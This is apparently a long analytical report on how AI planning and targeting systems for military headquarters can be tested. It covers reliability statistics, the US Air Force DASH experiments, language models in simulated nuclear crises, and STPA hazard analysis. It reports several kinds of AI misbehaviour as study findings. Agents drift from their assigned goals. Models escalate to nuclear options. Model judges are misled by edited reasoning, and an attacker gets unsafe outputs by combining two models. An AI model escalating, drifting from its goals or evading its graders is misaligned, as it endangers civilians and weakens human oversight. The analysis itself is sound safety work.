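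Two staffs could therefore give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans, though neither has made a mistake. An experienced officer can judge each plan, but testers assessing the system have to measure its run-to-run variance, which is how much the output differs when the task is repeated.

**Evidence currency** is the assumption that a past test result still describes the system in service until someone declares a change. This assumption fails for many trained models. Kroll and Berzins describe hospital programs that predict sepsis. The programs improved detection at first, but some became less useful over time in the same hospital, and others worked poorly when moved to a different one.

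A system can also distort the data that engineers later use to improve it. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that recommends engine repairs. Technicians follow the recommendations, so the records show those steps before each successful repair, and the next version recommends them again while better repairs remain untried. The headquarters system has the same problem. Its ranking program learns only from choices among the ten targets it displays, so if it wrongly ranks an object 300th, it gets no data that could correct the error.

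Retraining produces a new software version, which can prompt a new test, but memory changes a system's behaviour without changing the version, so current practice doesn't call for a retest. On the naval task group, an officer coming on watch inherits a map that combines observations with the system's own inferences from earlier observations, without marking which is which. Engineers could freeze the memory to preserve the tested state, but the system could then no longer carry the map over from one watch to the next.

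Testers also need a **stable objective** to judge behaviour against. In another of Richard and colleagues' cases, a system that coordinates several levels of command moves one task ahead of another. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. Lower headquarters receive the same new tasks either way. Richard and colleagues cite experiments outside military command in which AI agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks. They found several proposed measures of this drift but no standard one.

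### Combining tested parts

Engineers usually test components first and then their interactions. This saves work if the system has **composability**, meaning that a component's test results remain a good guide to its behaviour inside the larger system. In conventional software, a fixed specification governs what components send each other. AI agents often send each other free text generated during the operation, so testers have no specification to check it against.

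Suppose the planning system's supply program assumes that a brigade will move on Thursday, and its strike program assumes Wednesday. Both estimates are sound on their own, and the conflict appears only when the system merges them. Staff officers might have noticed the conflict while discussing their drafts, but the software has replaced those discussions.

This concern has some experimental support. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time when attacking either model alone. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, so these rates don't apply to a headquarters, but it does show that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components appears safe.

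Testing the assembled system is not always enough, because variation between runs could hide the effect the test is meant to measure. Richard and colleagues report that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effect was smaller than the variation between runs of the same system.

Their conclusions have limits. They worked from public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of these problems, and formal guidance shows little of what experienced testers do in practice. They interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal relationships. They also inferred the effects of the seven properties by reasoning about test methods, without running experiments on a command system. Their study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a test result carries over to the battlefield, but it can't show how often a fielded system would fail.

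### What is new, and with which systems

The study excludes rule-based software, classical machine learning and language models that answer single questions without keeping context, so its findings apply more to systems like Agent Network than to a program that detects vehicles in drone video. The following comparison shows that some of the difficulties are much older than both kinds of system.

| Assumption | Ordinary complex software | Any trained model | Agentic system |
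|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | There are too many cases to test | No written rule separates one class of cases from another | Testers have to judge whole sequences of actions |
| Known inputs | Users and enemies enter unexpected data | Inputs can differ from the training data and still pass every format check | The system selects many of its own inputs |
| Fixed connections | Each new link adds interactions to test | Training alone changes little | The system can gain tools and partners in service |
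| Repeatability | Timing and random inputs can change results | Language models often vary between runs; many other models do not | Variation builds up from step to step |
| Evidence currency | The world changes while the code stays the same | Accuracy can fall as the training data age | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| Stable objective | Designers state the objective | The training objective may be a poor substitute for the real one | Priorities can change during an operation |
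| Composability | Sound parts can combine badly, as at NORAD in 1979 | One model's errors become another model's inputs | Parts exchange text that no specification governs |

The assumption that software is deterministic, which the Air Force questioned in its draft revision F, is only part of the problem. Between retrainings, the headquarters' ranking program could well give the same ranking for the same data every time, and testers would still not know how it would rank an object unlike any they had tried. Repeatability helps them investigate a failure, but it doesn't supply the missing specification.

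Critics of AI testing can also expect too much of conventional testing. Kroll and Berzins repeat the engineers' saying that tests can show that problems exist, but not that there are none, and this applies to the no-strike rule too. But a programmer can read the rule, unlike learned behaviour, and reason about the cases that nobody tested.

### The case for existing systems engineering

Assaad and Hepworth (2025) argue in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* that discussions of military AI often overlook established processes that would transfer to it. Hepworth directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, and Assaad also co-wrote the article on the three kinds of complexity. The paper's position is compatible with that article's, since one can think that AI makes harms harder to predict and still prefer to manage them with familiar tools.

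The model divides a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment. At every stage, the people responsible check legal and policy requirements, consider training and human involvement, and update the risk assessment. Each task must have a named person responsible for it, and records must show who decided what. The model focuses on technical accountability and does not cover ethics.

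Assaad and Hepworth apply the model to a tactical command system that connects drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms. During planning, the team decides what the system can and can't do and defines the commander's role. During design, it works out the requirements for each platform and looks for conflicts between them. During development, it tests each platform and then the whole system, including the commander, because a platform that works alone may fail when combined with others. After deployment, it assesses the risks of each operating environment and recertifies models to account for drift in the data.

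This answers several of the eight assumptions, at least in part:

- Declared limits on use help to bound the system's behaviour.
- Tests of the whole system address composability, and reviews of new interfaces address changing connections.
- Recertification addresses evidence currency when the data have drifted or someone has changed the software.
- Tests that include the commander at least examine human supervision.

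Assaad and Hepworth show who should do the assessment work and when, but they offer less on the technical problems, and much of the method still has to be invented. Testers who are required to test the whole system still need to know how to judge a system that selects its own inputs, how much variation between runs to allow, and how to distinguish a sensible new priority from a misreading of the commander's intent. A change in an agent's memory also differs from data drift, because it can happen while the incoming data look the same as before.

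Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, take a position in between. They work at fortiss, a Munich research organisation that offers to build such technology with defence partners. They accept that existing certification was designed for deterministic systems and doesn't accommodate the ways AI components fail. To handle constant updates, they propose incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the safety arguments affected by a change to a module. This would be far quicker than recertifying everything, but engineers must be able to trace the effects of each change. Agents that exchange free text and share memory make that difficult, so the proposal suits the fusion and ranking programs better than an agentic planner.

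The unpredictability of human staff officers is a fair reason not to demand perfect predictability from software. Officers also choose their own sources, remember last week's errors, reinterpret orders and produce different plans from the same facts. Armies have never had a full specification of how an officer will behave, so they manage the risk through training, supervision and limits on authority. But commanders have long experience of how officers fail, and officers don't all fail in the same way. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same moment in every headquarters that uses it.

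### When stopping is dangerous

If engineers can't predict everything a system will do, a natural precaution is to make it halt when it meets conditions outside the range for which it was validated. Safety engineers call this fail-stop behaviour. It works well for a factory robot, which usually becomes harmless when it stops moving. Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence it is often better to continue in a degraded state, because inaction can itself be a mission failure.

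Suppose a brigade is under attack and enemy jamming makes the positions from friendly transponders contradict one another. If the headquarters' fusion program shuts down, the artillery no longer knows where the friendly vehicles are, so it can hold its fire while the enemy advances or shoot and risk hitting its own side. If the program keeps running, it may show a clear map with the vehicles in the wrong places, which can also get their crews killed.

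If a rule halts the system under certain conditions, an enemy can create those conditions to stop it. Kroll and Berzins warn that adversaries may deliberately push a system outside the conditions its safety argument assumes. They suggest monitoring whether those conditions hold during use and preparing responses outside the AI, such as backup systems, hardware interlocks or an alert to the human team.

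The right response also depends on the function that has failed. In Assaad and Hepworth's example, the command system takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. This is a sensible default for an attack, since a delayed strike can usually be reconsidered, but it would be a poor one for a missile warning or an order to leave a position under shellfire. During jamming, the headquarters system could stop recommending targets but continue to show each friendly vehicle's last confirmed position and the time it was reported.

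Sofia and colleagues want systems to adjust during operation how much risk they accept. That is hard to reconcile with the US requirement that an official accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. Officials could approve a set of degraded modes in advance, but engineers would then have to analyse and test each mode as a separate configuration. Staff would also have to practise using the modes, and a fallback such as a paper map would help only if someone had kept it up to date.

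## How much can testing show about a learned command system?

A learned system has no full specification to check it against, but testers can still run it many times and count its failures. One possible claim about the hypothetical headquarters was that a medical vehicle appears among the top ten targets on no more than one in a thousand screens. If testers show the ranking program 300 screens and it never makes this mistake, the result still falls well short of supporting that claim.

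### What a clean record proves

Suppose the program fails on any given screen with probability p, independently of its results on the other screens. The chance of getting through n screens without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If the program fails on 1% of screens, ten times as often as claimed, its chance of getting through 300 screens without a failure is still 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Statisticians use this reasoning to set an upper limit on the failure rate. They find the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is roughly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so testers can rule it out with 95% confidence.

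| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Worst MIL-STD-882E probability level still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Probable |
| 300 | About 1% | Occasional |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Remote |
| 3 million | About one in a million | Improbable |

The limit is the highest failure rate consistent with the test record, and the true rate could be much lower. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one need about 470 trials to support a limit of 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much the system is used. Officials gave a figure of 13,000 targets for 38 days of the campaign against Iran, and a 1% error rate across that many targets would mean 130 errors.

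Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli showed that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing when lives depend on the software. They also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which engineers have been finding and fixing bugs, still require too much testing. Running several separately written versions side by side helps only if the versions fail independently, and experiments can't establish that at the very low failure rates life-critical software must achieve.

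Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

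Even modest reliability figures can be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, writes that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He considers such figures important for showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the British test. He doesn't expect quantification to be practical everywhere, so standards are unlikely to require it, and he warns that contractors who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

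Which view fits the headquarters depends on the part under test. A computer could probably run the ranking program on three million recorded screens in a matter of days, but establishing what every object on those screens really was would be harder. An exercise that includes the officer can't run faster than the officer works. At an hour each, 300 exercises would take one team a few months, but three million would take more than 340 years without a break. For the whole system, testing alone can support a claimed failure rate of around one in a hundred, or perhaps one in a thousand with a large budget.

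### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten trials

Many AI systems vary from run to run, so testers have good reason to repeat each scenario. Suppose a team writes 30 scenarios, runs the planning program ten times on each, and sees no failure in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 1%. But ten runs of one scenario share the same terrain, enemy and orders, and a program that succeeds once under those conditions will probably succeed again, so the actual limit is higher.

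Statisticians describe this with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every rerun has the same result as the first. For N runs in total and m runs per scenario, the number of independent trials they are worth is approximately

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 300 / 5.5, or about 55. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/55, or about 5.5%, instead of 1%.

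Rerunning the same scenarios more times adds little evidence that failures are rare. If the team ran each of its 30 scenarios a thousand times, the 30,000 runs would be worth about 60 independent trials. Running 300 different scenarios once each would give it 300 independent trials, provided the scenarios were independent of one another. Reruns are still necessary to measure how much results vary between runs.

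The calculation is approximate because the formula comes from work on the precision of averages, not on records without failures. The correlation describes how failures cluster, so the team can't estimate it from a record with no failures and has to take a value from tests of similar systems or assume one. The most cautious assumption is a correlation of 1, which makes the 300 runs equivalent to 30 trials and the limit about 10%.

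Statistics can't correct for test scenarios that differ from the actual war, because the limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of situation the testers sampled. If all 30 scenarios take place in open farmland, a clean record sets no limit on failures in a city. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in the field is necessarily lower than test estimates, because a finite data set can't cover the world's unlimited possibilities. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since testers can make an exercise harder than the war turns out to be. But Kroll and Berzins also ask whether an adversary could cause the loss of performance, which may be the bigger worry for a command system. A program that fails in one situation out of 200 meets a 1% limit, but an enemy who discovers that situation can create it every day.

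### Judging a plan right or wrong

Testing depends on testers being able to recognise a failure. They need what software engineers call an oracle, an independent standard for telling acceptable output from unacceptable. For the ranking program, the oracle could be a list of what each vehicle in the exercise really was. There is no list of correct plans for the planning program, and two experienced officers may disagree about the same plan.

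Testers can partly assess a learned command system by checking its plans against conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. No unit should run out of fuel before it reaches its objective, no two columns should need the same bridge at the same time, and no strike should fall within the protected distance of a hospital. A computer can run these checks millions of times. But a plan can pass them all and still leave a flank open, so someone with military judgement has to assess the rest. Testers can also simulate the battle, but the result then depends on the simulation's assumptions about how the enemy fights.

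Imperfect reviewers also weaken the statistics. If they catch only half of the bad plans, a clean record of 300 independent trials supports an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of bad plans, not 1%. This correction works only if the misses are random. If reviewers always overlook the same kind of error, such as using an outdated supply estimate, more trials won't reveal it.

Testers also have to judge the steps an agentic planner takes to reach its plan. Richard and colleagues list problems that testers can miss if they grade only the final answer, including a badly chosen tool, steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. Suppose the planner uses last week's no-strike list, and by luck no hospital has moved since. The plan is correct, and a reviewer who sees only the plan will pass it. The following week, a field clinic opens beside a fuel depot. The planner again uses an outdated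 list, which omits the clinic, and its plan includes a strike on the depot.

Testers can see this error in a complete log of the program's steps. They can write rules about the order of the steps, for example that the program must load the current no-strike list before it selects any target, and check every run against them automatically. These rules work even when the plans differ in content and wording. But they cover only the mistakes someone thought to write a rule for, and having experts label each step of each run is expensive.

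Testers can save money by having a second language model read and grade the logs. Richard and colleagues report that on software tasks, such judges were nearly as reliable as human graders when they could gather their own evidence. Results are worse elsewhere. In the first set of agent logs with expert annotations for testing these judges, no judge did well on every type of task. Verdicts also change when testers reword the grading instructions without altering their meaning. When researchers edited an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%.

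The last result is especially bad for military use, because an enemy who can influence what the planner writes may also be able to influence how the judge grades it. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges suit exploration and triage better than certification. A judge could, for instance, pick the 200 strangest of 10,000 logs for officers to read. The remaining logs would count as unexamined unless officers also read a random sample of them to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

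### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the few available comparisons between AI planning tools and military staff. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For each experiment, teams of company and Air Force programmers built tools for one step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Serving personnel then worked on simulated problems with and without the tools.

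One Air Force public affairs writer, Henley, wrote all the official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the first experiment, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) covers the third.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
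|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Produce complete courses of action |
| Teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Speed | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
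| Number of options | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options as people alone | No comparison published |
| Quality | Errors "on par with human error" | Accuracy on par with people; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% viable and valid, against 48% for people |

The gain in speed is probably too large to be explained by flaws in the design. The quality figures are less certain because some of the improvement could come from practice. In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools before facing similar but not identical ones with them. Having half the participants start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

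In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The 300 or so solutions to each problem are hardly independent. If the correlation between them were 0.5, all 6,000 would provide about as much evidence as 40 independent trials. The volume also creates work for the officer. If a tool produces 300 options and 70% are valid, 90 are flawed. DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team in charge of DASH 2, as saying that the tools could rank their own recommendations. An officer would presumably look at the top few, so the error rate among those matters most for safety, but the official account doesn't give it.

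Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same program, was more cautious than the press release. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that the software's plans weren't all viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, which makes them harder for a person to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of such an error, proposing a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor when the target is under cloud. He attributed these errors partly to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. According to Henley, one of the companies could have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to over 90% by changing one algorithm.

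DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison, but it set the best tool, with 97% valid plans, against typical human performance, at 48%. The public account doesn't give the other tools' scores, how many plans the evaluators judged, or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they had judged 100 independent plans from the best tool and rejected three, its true rate of invalid plans could still be nearly 8%.

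Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, and under stress people forgot details that the software retained. The company with the best tool had also cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. In a war, the information would keep changing, and somebody would have to repeat that preparation each time.

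DASH 3 also tested weather only in part, even though the one specific error that the general had described after DASH 2 involved weather. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The absence of hallucinations (outputs that a language model makes up) is encouraging but doesn't show that the tools had learned to account for cloud.

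None of the official accounts reports how often a plan would have endangered friendly troops or civilians, how much the output varied between repeated runs, or how the tools coped with jamming and false reports. "Viable and tactically valid" is a standard of military usefulness. A plan that meets it could still put a convoy of refugees at risk, while a plan can fail it harmlessly, for example by sending a tanker aircraft to the wrong place. The experiments support the claim that such tools can quickly give a trained staff a useful set of drafts when the data are in good order. They don't show how often a fielded system would fail, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

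Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how the Air Force went on to chain together software for the three DASH tasks in May 2026, with each tool's output feeding the next. One captain said that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. A chain needs its own tests. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, their errors were independent and no tool corrected an earlier one, the chain would be right only 73% of the time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed faster decisions, but he gave no error rate.

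The official account of a later DASH event also includes no error rates. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those in war, but they make a figure such as 97% harder to produce because evaluators will have more trouble agreeing on which plans are valid.

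### Language models in simulated crises

A planning tool can also be unsafe because it pushes a confrontation towards a wider war. Researchers can't start a real crisis to test this, so they give language models fictional ones and record what they recommend. The largest such experiment is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The researchers then changed which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, randomizing the order of the possible answers each time.

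In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose anything from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The extra sentences raised the rate for three models. The models differed much less on other subjects. The researchers couldn't reliably tell any two of them apart on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, so a test on one kind of decision is a poor way to predict how models will differ on another.

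Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses but used the scenario, not the response, as their unit of analysis, because responses to the same scenario are correlated. They also found a way to detect problems even though most of these crises have no agreed right answer. The order in which the options appear shouldn't affect the answer, so if it does, testers have found a problem. Testers at the headquarters could similarly rename units or rephrase a report and check whether the plan changes.

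The method detects only inconsistency, so a model that recommended a nuclear strike every time would pass. Some changes in the answer may also be justified, since a sensible adviser might give North Korea and France different advice. The researchers changed the order of the options between runs and used a setting that allows considerable randomness, so the 43% figure combines both effects. A product with a different setting could be more consistent without giving better advice.

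Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how behaviour develops over a longer crisis. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

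Deadlines made a large difference to the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games against the other models without a time limit and six of eight (75%) with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. The number of games was small, but Payne also found that one model seemed passive in open-ended games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have judged that model cautious.

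The game format may have encouraged some of the escalation. Every game ended with a winner, so a model that backed down risked losing, whereas real leaders on both sides can survive a compromise. The models also played heads of state, while a planning program in a division headquarters has a narrower task and an officer reads its proposals.

Earlier experiments raised similar concerns about models that developers have since replaced. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let models run several invented countries and found that they tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared simulated teams with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring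 Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and found that rewording a prompt or running it again changed the decisions.

None of these studies tested a fielded command system. They used general-purpose models with short instructions, whereas a military contractor would add doctrine, live data, restrictions and further training, any of which could make the software more or less likely to escalate. Rates such as 8% or 23% therefore can't go into a hazard analysis for the headquarters. The studies are more useful for designing the headquarters' tests, because they identify conditions that can change a model's advice, including deadlines, the country it advises and the wording of the request. If testers keep these conditions fixed, even a long series of tests without failures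 won't show how the planning program behaves when a crisis changes them.

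## How can hazards be found when nothing has to malfunction?

Testers will know to vary a deadline or the wording of a request only if someone has realised that it matters. Hazard analysis should identify what to vary. But failure-mode analysis starts from parts that break, so it can miss hazards in the hypothetical headquarters, where people could die while every program works as its developers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson based on her theory that accidents are failures of control, starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

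Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) summarise the four steps of an STPA analysis in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (STAMP is Leveson's accident model). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, identify which control actions would be unsafe, and trace the scenarios that could lead to them.

### Losses and hazards

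A loss is any harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so the result depends on whom the analysts count. For the headquarters, suppose they settle on four losses:

- **L1:** The division's fire kills or injures civilians.
- **L2:** The division's fire kills or injures friendly troops.
- **L3:** An enemy attack succeeds because the division saw it or reacted to it too late.
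- **L4:** The fighting widens in a way the government did not intend.

If a program office cared only about its own soldiers and left out L1, nothing in the later steps would put it back.

The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses in the worst conditions. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, advises drawing the system's boundary to include conditions over which designers have some control. Designers can't control whether refugees are walking down a road, but they have some control over whether a strike is approved on a road that no sensor has observed for twenty minutes, so the approved strike is a hazard. Two other hazards are a map that shows friendly troops in the wrong place and an unwatched approach to the division's position.

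### Who controls what

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a program, sends control actions to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents how the controlled process works and its current state. For a person, the model is an understanding built up through training and experience.

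| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition office | The contractor | Sets requirements, accepts new versions | Test reports, complaints from the field |
| Contractor's training team | The ranking program | Chooses data and loss function, installs new versions | Error scores, the officers' stored choices |
| Division commander | The officer | States the intent and the limits on force | Briefings |
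| Fusion, ranking and planning programs | What the officer sees and considers | Classify objects, rank targets, propose plans | Sensor data, typed reports |
| Officer | Units and drones | Approves, alters or rejects plans | The map, ten targets and the plan |
| Units | Their weapons and vehicles | Fire, move, observe | Their own sight, radio |

Treating a recommendation as a control action is a modelling choice, since a recommendation isn't strictly a command. The choice is reasonable here because the programs determine which ten of four hundred objects the officer considers.

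The diagram shows two things that a list of components would hide. First, when the officer approves a target, the click sends an order to the guns and also becomes training data, so the officer helps train the ranking program, perhaps without knowing it. Second, no information flows from the battlefield to the training team, so the team learns that an officer approved a strike on a truck but not that the truck was full of farm workers.

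Dobbe lists four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of the system. The training team fails the third condition. Dobbe's example of such a gap is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many lost homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that the system had no representation of what an error would do to a family.

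### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when it is necessary, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop too soon. Analysts check every action in the structure against all four, so fifteen actions would give them sixty questions. Here are five of the answers for the headquarters:

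| Type | Control action | Unsafe when | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planning program does not propose moving a friendly patrol | The same plan shells the wood where the patrol is hiding | L2 |
| Harmful | The ranking program puts a white van in the top ten | The van is carrying wounded people | L1 |
| Too late | The planning program correctly recommends a strike on a rocket launcher | The launcher has left by the time the shells land, and civilians have arrived | L1 |
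| Too long | The planning program keeps the drones over one sector | The enemy is approaching from the other flank | L3 |
| Harmful | The training team installs a new version of the ranking program | An operation is under way and nobody has told the officers | L1, L2 |

In one example of a late recommendation, a drone films a rocket launcher in a wood at 10:00. The fusion and ranking programs need one minute and the planning program two, so the plan is ready at 10:03. The officer is dealing with another attack and approves the plan 14 minutes later, at 10:17. The guns need five minutes, so the shells land at 10:22. But the launcher drove off at 10:12, and three families took shelter in the wood at 10:15.

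The classification was right, the ranking was sensible and the plan was sound when the program made it. A tester who replayed the recorded data and graded the plan would mark it correct, because a replay leaves out the time the plan spent in the officer's queue. Faster software wouldn't have helped. The shells would have landed at 10:19 even if the three programs had taken no time, and a program that produces more plans per hour makes the queue longer. Barrett and colleagues expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent because AI and its human controllers can work at such different speeds.

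Analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint. Here, the constraint could be that the guns may fire on a mobile target only if a sensor has confirmed it in the previous two minutes. Engineers can build that rule into the system, and testers can check it.

### From an unsafe action back to the training data

The fourth step is to ask why a controller would take the unsafe action. Suppose the ranking program puts a van full of wounded people in the top ten. The cause could be **unrepresentative data**. In the campaign that supplied the training cases, the enemy moved ammunition in white vans, and analysts rightly ranked those vans high. In the current campaign, volunteers use white vans to evacuate the wounded.

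The program may also have learned a **proxy objective**. The training team wants it to rank objects by military value, but the loss function measures how well it predicts officers' choices. Tired officers tend to approve whatever is at the top of the list. Each approved van then counts as a correct prediction, so the measured error falls even though the danger to the wounded has increased. Barrett and colleagues describe the general case, in which a controller believes the AI pursues one goal, but training has rewarded a slightly different one and the controller's tests cannot reveal the difference.

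This has happened outside the military. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past health costs to measure medical need. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Its developers missed the problem even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

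A third possible cause is an **unannounced update**. Over several weeks, the officers have noticed that the program overrates vans, and they reject them by habit. The training team fixes the fault and installs a new version overnight, but the new version overrates tractors with trailers, which local families use to flee. The officers still watch for vans because their process model describes the old version.

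None of these causes involves a bug, and different people would have to address them. The training team would have to check the program against recent cases from the area where the division is fighting. Units would have to report what each strike hit, and the reports would have to reach the contractor. The acquisition office would have to forbid new versions during an operation unless the officers have been told about them and have practised with them.

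Analysts must also consider orders that people give correctly but nobody carries out. For example, the officer might cancel a strike at 10:18, but the guns fire anyway because the cancellation is waiting behind video traffic on a jammed radio link.

### Hazard analysis adapted to AI

To help analysts with the fourth step, Barrett and colleagues, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, examined how AI could make each part of a simple control loop inadequate. In this loop, people supervise a system that contains AI. They turned their findings into a table of prompts and tried it on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags planned bombings, while staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages.

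The exercise produced some plausible scenarios. In one, staff miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and make the wrong correction. In another, an update arrives after the plotters have changed their code words. In a third, people depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its errors, which could easily happen in a headquarters that has stopped keeping a paper map. Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, but they tested it on their own case and didn't compare it with other methods. They also left out AI that advises a human controller, AI that acts as the controller, and interactions among several AI agents. Their table therefore suits the contractor's supervision of the ranking program better than the officer's use of it.

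*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) deals more closely with the officer's side. It presents its method as a way to analyse an AI assistant for command and control, though its worked example is a fictional airport where AI recommends changes to the landing order. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency.

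The method, which is not STPA, represents the person and the machine as two linked cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Analysts examine each point where information passes between the cycles. They consider whether the machine's output is accurate, biased, variable or sensitive to small changes in the input, whether it conveys its uncertainty accurately, and whether it remains robust near the edge of its intended conditions. They also consider whether the person will use the output as the designers intended.

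For the airport, this analysis found two problems, a recommended landing order that keeps changing and one that takes the controller too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the software or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues traced the second problem to unusual input data and excessive sensitivity to small changes. They ran no experiment, so the paper shows how to look for such failures but not how common they are.

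One standard remedy for an unstable output is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a warning light that flickers around 50% could turn green only above 55% and red only below 45%. The headquarters could do the same to stop its top ten from reshuffling every few seconds. But a list that resists small changes will also be slower to show a real change, so the fix could produce more late recommendations. Analysts would have to repeat the third step after every such fix.

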